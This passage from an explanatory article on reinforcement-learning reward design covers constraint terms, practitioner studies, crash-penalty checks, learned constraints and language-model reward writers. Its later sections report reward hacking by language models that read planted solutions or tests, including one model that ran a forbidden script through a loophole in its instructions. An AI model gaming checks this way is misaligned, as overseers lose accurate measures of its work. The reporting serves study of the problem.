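where $T_f$ is the time the foot spent in the air, in seconds, multiplied by a factor that rises from 0.2 at a height of 5 cm to 1 at 15 cm. A half-second step at 5 cm gives $T_f = 0.1$ and costs 2.8, while the same step at 15 cm costs 1.2. No step can earn more than zero, so the robot can't profit from hopping or from holding a foot up for longer than 0.8 seconds. The designers switch the term off when the robot is meant to stand still.

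The air-time term applies only when a foot lands, so it does not penalize a foot that never leaves the ground. The reward therefore also includes a penalty for sliding feet and a term for tracking ankle position. A designer who copied the air-time term without these two would bring the shuffling back.

The weights also make sense only together with the exact formula. *CLOT* gives air time a weight of 160 and joint positions a weight of 1, probably because rewards for air time usually arrive only when a foot lands. These four limits look like responses to failures, but the tables of terms don't list those failures, so someone adapting the reward can't tell which limits are still necessary.

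### A reasoning model's reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model's reward had far fewer parts, and its developers explained where one of them came from. They first trained a version called R1-Zero with two rewards. The accuracy reward checked the final answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags.

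R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This is clearly a constraint term, because mixing languages did not make the answers wrong. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because people preferred the result. The format reward is also a constraint, though it helps measurement too, because it lets a program separate the reasoning from the answer.

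R1-Zero's reward had no anti-exploitation term. Instead, DeepSeek avoided scoring reasoning with a learned reward model, because it found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large training runs. This works only where a program can check the answer well. For software repair, where tests are easier to exploit, the Qwen Team's 2026 reward combined the test results with an anti-exploitation term, the penalty for copied fixes described earlier.

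### How experts choose rewards

DeepSeek changed its reward after seeing what training produced, and most designers work this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They tried a reward, looked at the trained agent, adjusted the reward and trained again.

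Designers risk tuning the reward to one training method without noticing. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

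They trained agents with 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by true success during training, and repeated this with different settings. For comparisons between algorithms, which took more computing time, they used 107 rewards written by experts. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
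| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Algorithm, A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

How well a reward worked in one setting was almost no guide to how well it would work in another. One reward produced 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with DDQN, but only 107 with A2C. A repeat with 30 more runs confirmed the difference, though it was smaller.

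Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward, which explains part of the disagreement between rankings at different discount factors. Changing the learning rate can't do that, yet the rankings barely agreed when only the learning rate changed. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the one that gives 1 for each fed step and nothing else.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward for the same task. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. Everyone received $40, and the designers of the ten best agents earned another $10.

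In a study by Booth and colleagues, 97% of participants added shaping to the reward, although all of the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward. The researchers computed the best policy under each final reward and compared it with the best policy for the real task. The rewards led to the right behaviour 83% of the time when food and water were close together, but only 47% of the time when they were as far apart as possible.

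The main cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed, without working out how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the scores looks sensible.

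A rough calculation shows why. At the water, the agent is thirsty about a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. A successful trip consists of nine hungry steps (2.7), about ten steps of eating before thirst returns (10), and nine hungry and thirsty steps back (−9). That totals 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. The real average is lower because the agent often gets thirsty before it reaches the food. If the food is only three steps away, the same calculation gives 0.49 per step, so a designer who tested only that layout would miss the fault.

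The researchers also retrained agents with every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people in this comparison, 15 had discarded a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. This doesn't show that the final choice was bad for the algorithm its designer had picked. The study also covered only one toy task, many participants were students, and an hour is much less than a real project takes. Still, an engineer who copies a published reward but changes the algorithm risks missing a reward that would work better with the new one.

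### What price does a reward put on a crash?

Designers can find some faults in a reward without training an agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. Designers can use some of these checks to find outcomes that a reward omits or counts twice. For instance, separate penalties for collisions and repair costs would count the damage to the car twice.

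A revealing check is to compare the returns of whole rollouts that people can easily rank. Knox and colleagues calculated the return for a car that drives well but crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a car that arrives safely. People would rather leave the car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash. But of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

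| Driving task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection with a clear view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crowd task, the paper prints −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out part of the speed-dependent penalty. The corrected value in the table gives the paper's own final result.)

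The CARLA reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of further driving offsets the damage penalty. Leaving the lane subtracts another 2, equivalent to two metres of driving. The reward does discourage crashing, because a crash ends the drive and forfeits the reward for the remaining 500 metres, but it provides no incentive to stay parked, even if a crash is certain.

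The last two rewards in the table put the rollouts in the right order, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they accept. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the return of each rollout. For the intersection, this gives $p = (-1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835$. A policy that crashes on 16% of its trips would still earn more than one that never sets off. The crowd reward requires a success rate of 96.2%. Its trips are only 40 metres long, so it accepts about one crash per kilometre. That was the strictest of the nine, and it allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

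By the same equation, the CARLA reward would have to subtract about 2 million per crash to require about 2,000 km between crashes, roughly what Knox and colleagues estimate for those drunk teenagers. An untrained car that crashes constantly would then learn to stay parked, which is the inaction trap. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers could also avoid choosing the penalty by hand if they set a limit on the crash rate and used a multiplier that adjusts itself.

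The same check works for other agents. In the coding example from the first section, a successful repair earned 1 and deleting the user's files subtracted 0.5. A repair that deletes the files earns 0.5, which is more than the 0 for doing nothing. If the user would rather keep the bug than lose the files, the penalty must exceed 1. If the user would stop using the agent once it deleted files in one of every 100 repairs, the penalty must be about 100.

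### Reading what the agent did

Knox and colleagues could check how heavily a reward penalizes crashes because crashes are a known kind of failure. To find failures nobody has thought of, designers mostly look at rollouts, especially those with high scores. Ban and colleagues found garbled text in their image generator's output this way.

Knox and colleagues suggest that the designer take a rollout with some undesirable behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculate the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward is encouraging the behaviour and needs a different term. If the edited version has the higher return, the agent hasn't learned well enough, and a new penalty may only complicate the reward.

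One of the papers they reviewed, on a racing game, shows how this comparison can identify a term that should be removed. The trained cars stayed near the centre of the track instead of taking the best line through bends, because the reward subtracted more the further a car was from the centre. The designer had guessed that good driving meant staying near the centre, and the penalty limited how well the cars could drive.

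### Learning limits from demonstrations

People who do a task well often avoid things that a designer forgot to forbid. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) uses recordings of an expert to recover these missing constraints. The method starts with a simple task reward, then looks for behaviour that would earn more reward but the expert never shows.

They assume that the expert produces a rollout $\tau$ with probability

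$$p(\tau) \propto e^{\beta r(\tau)} \prod_t \zeta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the task return, $\beta$ measures how strongly the expert pursues it, and $\zeta$ is a network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether an action is allowed in a situation. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train an agent to maximise the task reward while mostly avoiding actions that $\zeta$ marks as forbidden.
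2. Update $\zeta$ so that it rises on the expert's actions and falls on the agent's actions. Actions that both take often roughly cancel out.

An extra term keeps $\zeta$ close to 1 unless the recordings support a lower value, so the method searches for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behavior.

In one test, an agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a rectangular track, earning a reward of 3 each time it entered a marked tile. An agent trained on that reward alone moved back and forth at one tile and earned more than the expert, who drove around the track. Because the expert never reversed, the method learned a constraint that forbade the back-and-forth movement and so served as an anti-exploitation term. A new agent trained with this constraint matched the expert.

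The learned constraints can also apply to other agents. In another experiment, simulated robots could move backwards more easily than forwards, and the experts stayed out of a region behind the start. Anwar and colleagues learned this limit from a four-legged robot, then used it to train the same robot with two legs disabled and a simple robot with a different task. Both performed as well as the expert. Two simpler methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the new agents did worse than agents trained without any constraint.

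The method cannot tell whether an expert avoids an action because it is harmful or only because they never thought of it, since the recordings look the same in both cases. An agent trained this way could therefore be barred from a good strategy that no human uses. The mathematics also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the limits are absolute. Anwar and colleagues list both assumptions as things to improve.

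### Letting language models write the reward

In 2023, a system called Eureka used a language model to automate the whole trial-and-error process. The model wrote several reward functions as code, a simulator trained an agent with each one, and the model revised the best of them using statistics for each term. On standard robot tasks, the resulting rewards matched or beat expert-written ones.

However, Eureka's model received only numbers, and very different behaviour can produce the same numbers. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) give the example of a humanoid robot that has to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package instead. The package still reached the target, so the success rate gave no reason to change the reward.

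The Reward Design Agent adds GPT-5, a model that can watch video. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards with one part for each subtask. After training, it watches the rollouts, scores each subtask, describes what went wrong, and revises both the list of subtasks and the code. In the package task, one early robot leaned on the box with its chest. The model changed the subtask to require contact with both hands and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so pushing with the chest no longer earned that reward.

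That new term is a constraint, because the box really did reach the target before the term was added. The model's written explanations also record how the reward changed, and a designer could read them when deciding whether to keep a term.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with Eureka, the benchmarks' own rewards, and a reward of 1 for success alone. Another language model, GPT-4.1, watched videos of the trained robots and judged how well they followed the instruction. All figures run from 0 to 1.

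| Reward | Tabletop: followed instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: followed instruction | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success alone | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(The paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the humanoid rewards written by people. Either way, they did much worse than the generated ones.)

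The two automatic methods performed similarly on the 12 tabletop tasks. On the four humanoid tasks, robots trained with rewards based on video analysis followed the instruction much better but succeeded somewhat less often. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the video analysis to Eureka and starting each round from the last round's best agent raised the instruction score from 0.31 to 0.82. Starting from the best agent without the analysis raised it only to 0.35, so nearly all of the gain came from the video analysis.

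The instruction scores deserve some caution because GPT-5 chose between rewards based on its own assessment of the videos, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company, so both models may miss the same faults. Wong and colleagues found such shared weaknesses among the judges in their coding experiments. Human ratings of the videos would be a better test.

The search also requires training many agents. One humanoid task took five rounds of eight candidate rewards, or 40 trained agents. With one candidate per round, success on the two test tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Even a skilled designer who tries four rewards in an afternoon is therefore searching much less thoroughly.

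### Testing whether a term helped

Designers can test a term directly by training again without it. In the lunar robot study, removing the posture limit sharply increased posture violations but changed most other measures little, which is good evidence that the term reduced violations and had few other effects. Comparing one run with the term to one without it is rarely enough, because chance differences between runs can be larger than the term's effect.

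Removing a term can also mislead a designer about its importance. If two terms discourage the same behaviour, removing either one changes little, and the designer may wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the designer tuned the other weights while the term was present, performance may drop without it only because those weights no longer fit. Booth and colleagues make the same point about comparing algorithms with a reward tuned for one of them.

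The test also needs a score that was not used in training, because the detector behind a penalty may miss exactly the exploits that the agent has learned. One solution is to plant exploits in the environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) added a small simulated file system to a collection of text games, with shortcuts such as a file containing the answer or code with a bug that the player could exploit. A program records whether the agent uses a shortcut, so nobody has to interpret its behaviour. Across 21 games, 12 language models used a shortcut in 17.2% of trials on average. The rate depended heavily on the type of shortcut. For example, GLM-5.1 read a hidden solution in 10% of trials but its opponent's secret instructions in 60%.

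*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) did the same with 89 realistic programming and system-administration tasks. Each task's solution and tests were in a folder the agent could open, and a monitor recorded every access. The table shows how often five models opened the planted files under three of the five sets of instructions.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
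|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is closest to a designer's situation, because a designer can forbid cheating in general but can't name an exploit that nobody has found. For four of the five models, the general warning roughly halved the rate, and naming the folder brought it close to zero. Reward terms probably have the same gap, since penalizing a known exploit is like naming the folder.

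The first column is harder to interpret because the note in the folder, as printed in the paper, describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. It's debatable whether that counts as reward hacking. The rates are also a minimum, because the monitor detects only planted exploits.

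Both studies varied the instructions given to trained models, not the rewards used to train them. To test a reward term, a designer could train one copy of a model with the term and one without, then compare them on shortcuts that played no part in training. The comparison should include how often each model solves tasks honestly, since a model that no longer attempts the tasks also leaves the planted files alone. Roth and colleagues calculate this rate only from games without a hack, which could skew it. Models hacked more on harder games, so the remaining games may be easier.

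Designers need more than one set of planted exploits, because how often a model cheats depends on the test. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models in their study on two other tests of reward hacking. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in the first, where a model could pass only by contradicting the specification, but on no more than 2% in the second, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened planted files more often than the other three models but cheated least on the first test.

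### The cost of many terms

Each added term makes the reward harder to test. The walking robot's reward has 16 terms, so removing one at a time and training five agents on each version takes 80 runs, plus five with the full reward. Those runs don't measure how terms interact, and 16 terms form 120 pairs. Trying just three weights for every term in all combinations would take about 43 million runs. Designers therefore tune by hand, which takes months for some walking robots, and they test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

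Terms can also conflict with each other. In a basketball task, the Reward Design Agent gave a humanoid one reward for catching the ball and another for throwing it into the hoop. The robot had to let go of the ball to score, but the reward for catching kept it from exploring throws, and repeated revisions did not fix this. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input, so that the reward for an earlier stage no longer competes with the reward for the next.

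Finally, the agent can raise each added term in an unintended way. Under length penalties, for example, models shortened their answers until accuracy collapsed. Even a plain prohibition can leave a loophole. In the August tests, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the folder, but it ran the solution script there, reasoning that this might be allowed because the rule mentioned only reading. A penalty triggered only by commands that display a file's contents would have the same loophole.
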